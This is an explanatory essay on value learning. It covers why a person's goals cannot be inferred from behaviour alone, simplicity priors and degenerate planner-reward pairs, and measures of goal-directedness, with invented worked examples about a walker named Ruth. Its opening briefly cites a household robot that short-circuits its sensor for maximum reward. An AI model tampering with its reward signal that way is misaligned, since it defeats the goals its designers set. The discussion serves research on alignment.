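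The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which addresses a different problem, that of an agent whose reward signals may be false. Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. It might conclude that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but if any corruption is possible, the cake reading could be the false one. The proof pairs every true reward function with its opposite, and every corruption with another that cancels the change, so the robot sees the same readings in both cases. The robot loses under one reward function whatever it earns under the other, as in Ruth's ten evenings.

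In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner takes the place of the corruption, since it stands between the true reward and what the observer sees. One reviewer of their paper thought this part contained little that was new and advised them to emphasise their results about simplicity instead.

The bound describes the worst case, which isn't always the right one to plan for. If we were 90% sure that Ruth likes the river, opening it on all ten evenings would have a worst-case regret of 10 but an expected regret of only 1. Being 90% sure is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that we cannot protect Ruth against our own ignorance unless we rule out some goals or consider them less likely than others.

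### Three yes-or-no choices

A small example shows why observation does not help. Suppose Ruth chooses between left and right only three times in her life, once on a dry evening, once on a wet evening, and once on an evening when she is late. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. Suppose there are also only two candidate reward functions, R and its negative, −R. Left is better on all three evenings under R, and right is better on all three under −R.

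A planner has to name a policy for R and a policy for −R, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 planners. Combined with two reward functions, they make 128 planner-reward pairs. Now we learn that Ruth turns left on all three evenings. If her reward function is R, her planner must answer R with "left, left, left", but it can answer −R with any of the 8 policies, so 8 planners are left. If her reward function is −R, the same reasoning leaves 8 planners again. (One planner, the unbreakable habit of turning left, is in both groups.)

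We have excluded 112 of the 128 pairs and know exactly what she will do, but we have learned nothing about what she wants. If all 64 planners were equally likely beforehand, the chance of seeing this policy is 8/64, or 1/8, under either reward function. Our odds on R therefore stay the same, whether they started at even or three to one. They would also stay the same if she had turned right every time, or turned left only on dry evenings.

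A uniform prior over planners is itself an assumption, and quite an odd one. It gives the planner that always chooses the better route a probability of 1/64, the same as the planner that always chooses the worse one. Suppose we instead give probability 1/2 to the planner that always chooses the better route and spread the other half evenly over all 64. The probability of three left turns is then 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 under R and 1/16 under −R. Observing those turns changes even odds to nine to one in favour of R, although we were quite unsure whether Ruth was rational.

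This assumption is fragile, however. If she turns right on the evening when she is late, the perfect planner fits neither reward function, and the odds return to even. Noisy rationality could repair the assumption by allowing her occasional slips.

### Adding noise

Suppose Ruth faces the same choice every evening, and R and −R, the tastes for left and for right, start out equally likely. With probability q she is noisily rational and takes the route she prefers on 80% of evenings, independently each time. With probability 1 − q she is noisily anti-rational and takes it on only 20%, again independently. Let q be 0.9, and suppose she turns left on 8 evenings out of 10.

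If her chance of turning left is 80%, the probability of her particular run of choices is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067. If it is 20%, the probability is 0.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 0.0000016, which is 4,096 times smaller. There are four combinations to consider:

| Taste and planner | Prior | Chance of left | After 10 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers left, rational | 45% | 80% | 89.98% |
| Prefers left, anti-rational | 5% | 20% | 0.002% |
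| Prefers right, rational | 45% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Prefers right, anti-rational | 5% | 80% | 10.00% |

The probability that she prefers left is the sum of the first two rows, or about 89.98%. We can get the same figure from a formula. Let w be the probability that she leans left, meaning that her chance of turning left is 80% and not 20%. Then

P(R | choices) = q · w + (1 − q) · (1 − w).

After ten evenings w is 4,096/4,097, so the probability of R is 0.9 × 0.99976 + 0.1 × 0.00024 ≈ 0.8998. If she keeps turning left most of the time, w approaches 1 and the probability of R approaches but never exceeds 0.9, which is q, our initial belief about her planner.

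We also can't learn from the evenings whether she is rational. The two rational rows still add up to exactly 90%, as they did before her first walk. Her choices show very clearly that she tends to go left, but this could be because she likes the river and reasons well or because she dislikes it and reasons badly, and the odds between those two explanations never change.

Most applications in effect set q to 1. The same ten evenings then make us 99.98% sure that she prefers left, and a few more would take us as close to certainty as we liked. With q at 0.5, those ten evenings would leave us at 50%, and so would any number of further evenings, as with the uniform prior over 64 planners.

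It is implausible that Ruth avoids the street four times out of five because she likes it, but more ordinary explanations have a similar effect. If we replace the anti-rational planner with an unbreakable habit that sends her left on 80% of evenings whatever she wants, and keep the starting probability at 10%, long observation raises the probability that she prefers left to about 91% but no higher.

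### How far the theorem reaches

The neighbours can still predict what Ruth will do, and a machine that only had to copy her walks would not need a reward function. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained, with some justification, that people mostly use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an expert, and that the usual methods do this well enough despite the ambiguity. The theorem matters to someone who wants to help Ruth do better, because that person has to know which of her turns are mistakes.

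It also allows fairly weak assumptions to resolve most of the uncertainty. Suppose that Ruth steps aside whenever a cyclist comes towards her, and that we are 99% sure she would rather not be hit. If she is either rational about everything or anti-rational about everything, her stepping aside raises the probability that she is rational from 90% to about 99.9%. A long record of left turns would then make us about 99.9% sure that she prefers left. This inference requires one confident claim about what she wants and the assumption that she reasons about rivers as she does about bicycles. If all 64 planners were equally likely, her behaviour around cyclists would not help us learn whether she prefers left, because a planner could be rational about bicycles and anti-rational about rivers.

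Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" in their result, which they compare with Hume's gap between is and ought. They think noisy rationality assumes too much and a bare preference for simplicity too little, but they see a large space to explore between the two. They hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and reward will make it possible to infer the rest from data.

Theorem 1 shows that the policy alone doesn't determine how to weight planners. The weighting has to come from somewhere else, but the theorem doesn't show that it requires a view about what counts as reasoning well. The theorem leaves open whether a general preference for simple explanations is enough, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to argue separately that it isn't.

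## Does choosing the simplest explanation settle it?

The neighbours face a similar difficulty even when they only want to predict what Ruth will do. If she has turned left on a hundred evenings, "she always turns left" fits the record, but so does "she turns left a hundred times and then right for the rest of her life". Nobody would use the second rule to predict her next turn, because it is more complicated and fits no better. This preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well is known as Occam's razor.

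Armstrong and Mindermann describe Theorem 1 as a no-free-lunch result, meaning roughly that no method can succeed if it treats all possibilities alike. Researchers usually get around such results by favouring simple possibilities. A general preference for simplicity involves no view about how people reason, so if the simplest planner-reward pair were also the right one, the neighbours could infer Ruth's goal without any normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is an argument that this approach fails.

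### Simplicity in bits

They measure simplicity by **description length**, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A policy that alternates between left and right a million times has a very short program. A policy that copies a million coin tosses needs about a million bits, because the tosses have no pattern. To turn this measure into Occam's razor, we give each explanation a starting probability that halves with every extra bit. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times less likely.

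We can try this on Ruth's three choices, where there were 64 planners and two reward functions, R (left is better) and −R (right is better). If we favour simple planners, arbitrary ones become less probable, such as one that pursues its reward only on wet evenings. Four planners have especially short descriptions: take the better route, take the worse route, turn left, and turn right. Suppose each of these has probability 1/4 and the other 60 have probability zero. If Ruth's reward function is R, "take the better route" and "turn left" both produce three left turns, so the probability of seeing them is 1/2. If it is −R, "take the worse route" and "turn left" produce them, and the probability is also 1/2. Since her choices are equally likely under both reward functions, we still learn nothing from them about what she wants.

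### Three degenerate pairs

The same thing happens with realistic policies, because some very simple constructions turn any policy into a planner-reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann build three, and call the pairs degenerate because the pairs fit the behaviour trivially.

1. **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Take Ruth's complete policy π and define a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Add a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Ruth wants nothing and just does what she does.
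2. **A greedy planner with a reward for following the policy.** Define a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 for the action π prescribes in each situation and 0 for any other action. Add the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It will follow π exactly. On this account, turning left is all Ruth wants when she turns left, and she never makes a mistake.
3. **The double negative of the second pair.** The negative of a planner p is the planner −p that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The negative of the greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Combined with −R_π, which gives −1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for everything else, it also follows π exactly. On this account, she always does the one thing she least wants to do.

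A machine designed to help Ruth should act very differently depending on which of these pairs it used. Under the first, nothing matters to her, so the machine could do anything. Under the second, it should reproduce her walks, including the evening she took a wrong turning in the fog. Under the third, it should do anything except what she would have done.

### How much the construction costs

Description length depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct account of Ruth and every other account takes a billion symbols. The simplest account would then be correct, but only because the inventor had built the answer into the language. For any two languages, the lengths of an account differ by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but that constant can be as large as you like.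 Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language **c-reasonable** for their purposes if converting any planner-reward pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its negation, never adds more than c bits to the description. They list the basic operations these conversions need: applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into an indifferent planner, turning a policy into R_π, attaching the zero reward or the greedy planner, and negating both halves of a pair. In most ordinary languages these operations take a few lines. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

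With this condition, Proposition 7 is easy to prove. Let (p*, R*) be the shortest pair that produces π. We can run p* on R* to obtain π, make π into an indifferent planner, and attach the zero reward. Writing K for description length and p_π for the indifferent planner,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p*, R*) + c.

The same argument works for the other two pairs, so all three are within c bits of the shortest possible pair.

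Proposition 8 concerns the negation of a pair. If (p, R) produces Ruth's policy, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. In a c-reasonable language, negating a pair adds at most c bits, and negating it again gives back the original, so

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

This applies to every pair, including the correct one. If the right account is that Ruth likes the river and plans well apart from a few lapses, another account of about the same length is that she dislikes the river and plans almost perfectly against her own interests.

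Both propositions are proven, given the condition on the language, but neither shows that the correct pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Proposition 7 puts the degenerate pairs near the minimum length, but the correct pair could be the shortest. Each extra bit also halves a pair's prior probability, so if c were 40 bits, a degenerate pair could satisfy Proposition 7 and still start out a trillion times less likely than the shortest pair.

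### Is the intended pair longer?

To show that simplicity picks the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need their Conjecture 9, that the complexity of the **intended pair** is not close to the minimum. The intended pair is the one that matches our judgements about what a person wants and where the person goes wrong. They cannot prove the conjecture because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair, and they suspect that anyone who had one would already have solved the problem. Instead, they give three mostly qualitative arguments for it.

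The first is that human irrationality is more complicated than it seems. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people. It would have to do the same for every other bias, in every situation. Irrationality can be hard to specify even though we recognise it easily, just as we recognise faces easily but programmers took decades to make computers do it.

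Their second argument is that the intended pair contains information that the policy doesn't. People disagree about what is rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that any particular division into planner and reward involves many choices that could have been made differently. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. A decomposition of Ruth's policy would therefore also contain information about whoever made it, such as their culture and what they had just been asked.

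Finally, they point out that philosophers have discussed rationality for thousands of years without producing a simple procedure for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Economists have one, revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want. It is often an acceptable approximation, but it implies that someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal wanted to fail.

The first version of the paper tried to make this part formal by assuming that adding the facts about a person's biases to the policy would lengthen the description by more than five times a certain constant. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called this a strong assumption without justification and asked for an upper limit on the constant, which could be large (NeurIPS peer reviews, 2018). The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing and raised the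 paper's score. The later version still calls the claim a conjecture, which seems right.

### Running time and balance

Perhaps description length is the wrong measure of simplicity. The program for the second degenerate pair is short, but it repeats work unnecessarily. To choose an action, the greedy planner compares the rewards of all available actions, and R_π runs Ruth's whole policy to compute each one. With 50 actions, it runs the policy 50 times when one run would be enough. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise slow programs. One adds the running time to the length, and the other adds only the logarithm of the running time. On the second measure, being 50 times slower adds less than six bits.

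Neither measure affects the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward and runs the policy once. The other two pairs require the extra assumption that a planner may read the source code of its reward function as well as evaluate it. If the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches", the planner can run the policy once and copy the result. It still behaves exactly like the greedy planner for every reward function, but without the wasted time.

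Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Some people have suggested requiring the two to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures. For example, we could say that Ruth wants nothing on weekdays, when her planner contains her turns, and that at weekends she greedily collects a reward for doing what she does. This divides the complexity between planner and reward, and we could get any other proportion by changing the days. Armstrong and Mindermann say there is no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler than this mixture, though they don't claim that the mixture is the simplest balanced pair. They also remark that most such suggestions come from a wish to escape the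 theorem and not from an understanding of planners and rewards, which may well be true but isn't an objection to the suggestions.

### Laws and initial conditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied on an online forum that the argument would prove too much if it worked, because physics has the same structure. Physicists explain the events of the world, E, by a set of laws, L, acting on initial conditions, C, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The conditions could be empty and the law could be "E happens", or the conditions could be the whole of E and the law could leave them unchanged.

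We can build these pairs from E with as few extra bits as Armstrong and Mindermann need to build theirs from π. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, these pairs are therefore within a few bits of the shortest pair of laws and conditions, yet nobody concludes from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

One commenter answered that physicists mainly want to predict events, and a degenerate pair predicts them perfectly well. With values, we want to do more than predict, because we hope to serve people's goals better than they do themselves. Kokotajlo replied that scientists also ask what would have happened under different conditions. To find out whether missiles would have flown if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet, we change the conditions and apply the same laws. If the law is just "E happens", changing the conditions makes no difference, so we would wrongly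 conclude that no missiles would have flown. The commenter thought we could answer such questions without dividing E into conditions and laws, by giving a good predictor a record in which someone posts the codes and asking it to predict what comes next.

A different objection seems stronger to me. The laws of physics take one state of the world to the next, so every moment gives us another example of what they do with a new input, but we only ever see what a planner does with one reward function. We have never seen, for example, what Ruth's planner would do with a hatred of water. Scientists can also set up new conditions in a laboratory, whereas nobody can give Ruth new desires and keep her reasoning the same.

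The physics parallel shows that Proposition 7 does not by itself prove that simplicity fails, because a degenerate pair can have close to the minimum complexity even in a subject where simplicity works well. But simplicity's success in physics gives us little reason to expect it to find the right planner.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Conjecture 9 can be true only if what Kokotajlo called the **Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis** is false. The hypothesis is that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If it is true, the shortest program for the policy works by applying the intended planner to the intended reward. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it would also contain the intended pair, and a search through programs from shortest to longest would reach the intended pair first.

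Invented numbers can illustrate what the hypothesis depends on. Suppose Ruth's intended reward function takes 2,000 bits and her intended planner takes 3,000, so the pair takes 5,000. If the shortest program for her policy runs that planner on that reward, it might take 5,010 bits, and the indifferent planner built from that program might take 5,040. The intended pair is then 40 bits shorter, so simplicity favours it by about a trillion to one. But if another program generates the same policy in 4,000 bits, perhaps by describing habits and reflexes without mentioning goals, the indifferent planner takes about 4,030 bits, which is 970 fewer than the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions are true in both cases.

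The hypothesis probably holds for some agents and not others. It is plausible for a chess program, because the shortest description of everything the program would do is surely "search ahead for moves that lead to checkmate", with the details filled in, rather than a list of moves for every position. It fails for Ruth if she turns left in every possible situation, because "turn left" is shorter than any account of what she likes and how she plans. People are somewhere between these two, and the description lengths for a real human policy are unknown.

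Kokotajlo objected to each argument for the conjecture. He seems right that the first shows the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. A complete policy already specifies how much a given person would pay for chocolate after thinking of any given number, and so includes the exact strength of the anchoring effect. The intended pair adds only the judgement that paying more for this reason is a mistake.

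Against the second, he argued that one thing can contain more information than another without being more complex. We can work out from the true laws and conditions what would have happened in other circumstances, which we can't do from a bare list of events. But if those laws and conditions are also the shortest way to generate the list, they have the same description length as the list. As for past failures, physicists haven't yet found laws and conditions that account for all their data either, and they use many other rules of thumb besides simplicity, but nobody infers from this that the true laws must be longer than the list of events.

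### Two zipped files

Armstrong accepted that the first step of his argument, about the degenerate pairs, had much stronger formal support than the second. But he thought Kokotajlo had underestimated what the intended pair has to contain. That pair implies that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for chocolate that tastes better is not. More generally, it determines how far a person falls short of their own goals in every situation. The degenerate pairs make this trivial, because Ruth never falls short in the first two and falls short by the same amount at every step in the third. The intended pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that generates both the policy and a complicated list of mistakes.

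He compared the pairs to two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unzips into a picture, which stands for the policy, and perhaps a small blank image. The other unzips into the same picture and a second, complex one, which stands for the catalogue of mistakes. If the second picture is even slightly independent of the first, the second file must be larger.

Kokotajlo replied that this assumed the point in dispute, because the catalogue is not independent of the policy if his hypothesis is true. A photograph and its negative are both complicated, but a zip file containing both can be only slightly larger than a file containing one. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to construct the catalogue from the policy. But he said that this claim needed support, and he counted the fact that nobody had found such a construction as evidence against it.

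Nobody has found a way to read off the intended pair from the shortest program for someone's policy, but this is rather weak evidence against the hypothesis that it can be done. Nobody has a complete human policy to begin with, and there is no general method for finding shortest programs, so we would not expect anyone to have found a way even if one existed. The charge of begging the question therefore stands and Conjecture 9 remains unproved, but the hypothesis is no better supported.

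There are also reasons to doubt that the shortest program for human behaviour would contain a planner and a reward. Another commenter would have been astonished to learn that people really have a reward function in their heads and act to maximise it, though he thought the physical world might really work by simple laws. If people contain nothing like a planner and a reward, there is no reason to expect the shortest program for their behaviour to contain them either. Armstrong had similarly said that the simplest algorithm for a policy doesn't split it into two parts and recombine them. This is quite likely true of humans, but it is a claim about how they work inside, and neither man had an argument for it from description length alone.

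The commenter added that many decompositions must be about as complex as the correct one, so the chance that the correct one is the shortest is tiny. Kokotajlo answered that selection by Occam's razor isn't random. He said most of the rivals are some theory with a pointless twist added, and a search for the shortest program would find the theory before the twisted version. His answer works if the correct decomposition is the theory and its rivals are the twisted versions, which is what the hypothesis claims.

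The commenter who said that physicists mainly want to predict events also suggested looking for the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits all our evidence, including what people say about themselves. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be out exercising" seems to imply that his reward function isn't zero and that his planner is imperfect. Armstrong replied that speech is one more kind of behaviour, and that we can't infer people's preferences from it without an assumption about when they speak truly. A complete policy already includes everything Ruth would say, so the degenerate pairs fit her remarks as well. Under the second degenerate pair, she complains about the long way home because complaining is the only thing she wants to do at that moment.

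Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis. He thought Occam's razor was probably insufficient, and maintained only that Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled the hypothesis out. In an appendix to his reply, he expected human behaviour to divide into many components rather than neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to decide which components an AI should be faithful to (the reward) and which it should try to improve on (the planner). He thought they might never agree, since the answer could depend on subjective or philosophical considerations, including what rationality is. This is very close to saying that we need a normative assumption. He and Armstrong disagreed mainly about whether the paper had shown that we do.

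### Rewards or costs?

Even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true, Proposition 8 would still be a problem. Armstrong said that ruling out the three degenerate pairs would take only two bits of information, but that others almost as bad would then replace them. He thought the negation of the intended pair was a problem regardless of the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo replied that if Occam's razor couldn't distinguish a pair from its negation, it couldn't distinguish any theory from a version with two changes that cancel out, and would be useless everywhere. Armstrong thought the example showed instead that preferences are different from other subjects.

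A difference of a few bits can matter a great deal. If the negation were ten bits longer than the intended pair, simplicity would favour the intended pair by about a thousand to one. If it were one bit longer, the odds would be only two to one, and if the two were equally long, simplicity would favour neither. A planner that reversed only some goals would be less likely than one that reversed them all, because its description would have to list which goals to reverse.

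The shortest program that reproduces an agent's behaviour may be compatible with opposite accounts of its goals. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's choice of walking routes contains a table of numbers, low for the riverside and high for the street, and a routine that finds the route with the lowest total. An engineer would probably call the numbers costs and conclude that Ruth likes the river and plans well. Someone who called them rewards would have to conclude that she dislikes the river and plans her walks to get as little as possible of what she wants. Which description is shorter depends on whether the language has a shorter word for finding the largest number or the smallest, so its length is not evidence of what Ruth wants.

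If two changes to a physical theory cancel out, its predictions stay the same, so it hardly matters if we choose the changed version by accident. Here it matters, because a machine that got the sign of Ruth's goals wrong would keep her away from the river. Taken literally, the hypothesis says that the intended pair is shorter than every other pair, including its negation. But the reason for believing it, that the intended pair is hidden inside the shortest program for the policy, applies equally to the negation.

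The neighbours could break the tie by assuming that planning usually gets people more of what they want. A score that rewards competence would have the same effect. The assumption is modest and hardly anyone would dispute it, but it meets both conditions for a normative assumption because it can't be learned by observing Ruth and it concerns what counts as reasoning well. If the hypothesis were true, this might be the only normative assumption they needed.

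## Can a measure built on behaviour alone identify goals?

Several researchers have built scores for how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, which can be calculated without looking inside the system. If one of these scores reliably picked out the goal we would call the right one, behaviour and a few general principles would be enough to identify goals. Most are attempts to make an idea of Dennett's precise.

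### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, we assume that its parts do what they are for, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its position and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

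This requires only that we can predict a system better, or with less effort, by treating it as rational than by other means. The system needn't contain anything we would recognise as a belief or a plan. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without any search, is a much clearer case of a system worth treating as rational. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

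The stance also gives us a reason to reject one of the degenerate pairs, the account on which Ruth wants only to turn left whenever she turns left. We can't use this account to predict what she will do unless we already know her whole policy, so talking about what she wants doesn't make prediction any easier.

Dennett gave no formula for his test, and people apply it generously. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a therapist by spotting keywords and turning users' statements into questions. He was alarmed at how quickly sensible people became attached to it. A stricter test would compare explanations by simplicity. *Goal-directedness*, a researcher's early notes for a project on the subject, calls an agent goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does.

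The notes also point out that simplicity depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose an agent collects some objects and leaves others that look identical. We could list its choices one by one, but it would be much shorter to suppose that the chosen objects share a property we can't see. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* denies that any such measure can be objective, but formal measures at least require their designers to state what the observer contributes.

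### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation of probability. They describe a device directly, as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal that it pursues. The observer starts by giving each kind of explanation a probability of 1/2. After watching the system for a while,

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for the devices.

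Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 different deterministic devices. Agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. An agent took a best step towards its balloon except on a fraction ε of occasions, when it took some other step, and the researchers averaged over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

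When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. They favoured the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to one when the system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. Neither kind of explanation fit a hundred random steps well, and the odds slightly favoured the device, at 92%.

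In another run, the system headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation was about a trillion times more probable than the agent explanation. But cognitive scientists had suggested that people often switch goals halfway, so Orseau and colleagues also tried agents that could do this. The agent explanation was then about 700 trillion times more probable. The path was the same, so the result changed only because of the assumption about whether agents can switch goals.

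That is an assumption about cognition, but I doubt it is a normative one. The observed path was far more probable under the model of switching agents than under the model of single-minded agents, which is evidence for the switching model. An observer can learn some facts about how agents reason by checking which model best predicts their behaviour.

The formula can, however, fail to identify the sign of a goal, because ε can be anything up to 1 and so the agents include some that almost always take a wrong step. Suppose Ruth has two options at her fork and turns left on 8 evenings out of 10. If her goal lies to the left, she took the best action 8 times, and the formula gives her sequence of choices a probability of 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495. If her goal lies to the right, she took the best action twice, and the probability is the same. Her choices therefore favour neither goal, and observing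 more evenings would not change this.

Two things hid this problem on the grid. First, with four directions to choose from, "anything but the best step" is a vague prediction, so a mostly wrong agent explains a path less well than a mostly right one. Second, the list of goals did not include "stay away from the magenta balloon". The list also excluded every goal of the form "follow exactly this path", and it made the verdict on one run look more secure than it was. In that run, a system that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that someone might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but no agent on the list had that goal.

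Orseau and colleagues also describe a version without a handwritten list of goals, in which any computable goal is allowed and shorter ones start out more probable. This brings back the problem with simplicity, because we can describe any agent as a device by adding an interpreter of fixed length. The agent description can therefore never be shorter than the device description by more than a fixed number of bits. Penalising computing time loosens this limit, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty leaves out the agents' planning. They suggest compensating by counting every bit of a goal's description twice, which would penalise a goal that contains the whole policy much more than a goal like "reach the magenta balloon". But we could not determine by observing the system whether to count each bit twice or three times.

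### Doing better than the alternatives

Shimi proposed a measure called **focus**, which separates pursuing a goal from achieving it. For example, AlphaGo still tries to win when it plays a stronger program. Shimi defined a goal as a set of situations the system might try to reach. He compared the system's policy with the policies that reinforcement learning would produce for that goal, after anything from a little training to a great deal. The closer the match, the more focused the system is on the goal. Every system is perfectly focused on the trivial goal of being in some situation or other, so he added a penalty for trivial goals.

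Treating goals as situations to reach rules out rewards for particular actions, such as turning left regardless of where it leads. The comparison with trained policies also assumes that a system that tries and fails will make the same kinds of errors as a half-trained learner, so a system with human biases might not count as trying. Although focus is a measure of behaviour, this second assumption seems to be a view about how goal-seekers think, or at least about how they learn.

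The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that doesn't need a model of learning. Her idea is that a policy gives good evidence of a goal if few policies achieve that goal as well and the goal is short to state. In her definition, a policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

for every policy π′ that gets at least as much expected utility as π. K is description length. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is a charge for unusual beliefs, which measures how far ζ departs from a standard starting point, ζ₀, that favours simple environments. So any program that does as well as π must be longer than the goal and the beliefs together by at least g bits. If no program at all can do as well, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed. She also showed that if two policies have the same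 goal, the one with the higher g gets more of what it is after.

Description length here measures how rare a policy is. If we wrote programs by tossing coins, a policy that needed 20 bits would turn up roughly once in a million attempts. We can illustrate the idea by counting policies directly in a simple case with invented numbers.

Suppose an agent walks through a maze with ten left-or-right turns, and only one sequence of turns leads to the food. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies, and the agent's is the one that gets there. To score a goal, we find what share of all policies do at least as well by it as the agent does, convert this share to bits, and subtract the length of the goal:

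score = −log₂(share of policies that do as well) − K(goal).

| Goal | Policies that do as well | Bits earned | Bits to state it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the food | 1 of 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Follow this exact table of turns | 1 of 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Avoid the food | all 1,024 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The table of turns explains the behaviour perfectly, but the penalty for its length cancels what it gains from that fit. "Avoid the food" scores zero because the agent did as badly by that goal as possible. An empty goal also scores zero, since every policy does equally well by it. The score therefore rules out all three kinds of degenerate pair and also the negation of the intended pair, which simplicity alone could not do.

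The margin depends on what we compare the agent with. Most of the 1,024 policies are arbitrary lists of turns, so doing better than them shows little. Suppose we instead compare the agent with short programs that can read the map, and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program for the agent's policy takes 5 bits, the goal of reaching the food now gets 5 bits and scores 5 − 3 = 2. The table of turns also gets 5 bits, but we can state it with the same 5-bit program, so it scores 0 again. Avoiding the food still scores −4. The ranking is unchanged, but the lead has fallen from 7 bits to 2, or from 128:1 to 4:1 if we read the bits as odds.

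The score has fallen because a program that can read the map doesn't have to contain the ten turns. It can encode the goal in 3 bits and an instruction to search in 2 more. In a maze with a thousand turns, an agent that found the food would score 997 compared with random lists of turns, but still about 2 compared with programs that can search, as long as we didn't count running time. Which comparison is right depends on what else we think might have been walking through the maze, and we can't learn that from the agent's turns.

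This measure assumes that agents usually do well by their own goals, and it sets a standard for doing well. It assumes nothing about how they do it, so an agent that searches the map and one that has memorised the turns get the same score. If "assumptions about cognition" means assumptions about an algorithm, the maze example makes none. However, competence is also the assumption that could decide between the intended pair and its negation, and it is just as normative here, though it concerns only performance.

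The assumption also gives the wrong answer when an agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose Ruth wants to get home early and could walk by any of eight routes. She always takes the river path, which is the slowest, only because she thinks the short street is a dead end and has never heard of the others. All eight routes get her home at least as early as the river path does, so the goal of getting home early scores 0 bits. Only one of the eight follows the river, so the goal of walking by the river scores 3 bits. Counting would therefore favour the wrong goal. Under Kosoy's own formula, attributing a false belief about the street to Ruth could still give the right answer, provided that the penalty for that belief was small enough.

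### How much a goal helps us predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's view that ascribing a goal is justified if it helps us to predict. They measure how much it helps, and call the result **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG. They take a utility function and, for each level of success an agent could have, find the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. The idea is to assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. In ordinary planning problems, these policies turn out to be noisily rational ones, with the sharpness β running from careless to perfect. MEG is the improvement in prediction that the best of them gives over guessing at random:

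MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of actions available and the average runs over what the agent actually does. If the agent makes several decisions, we add up the improvements.

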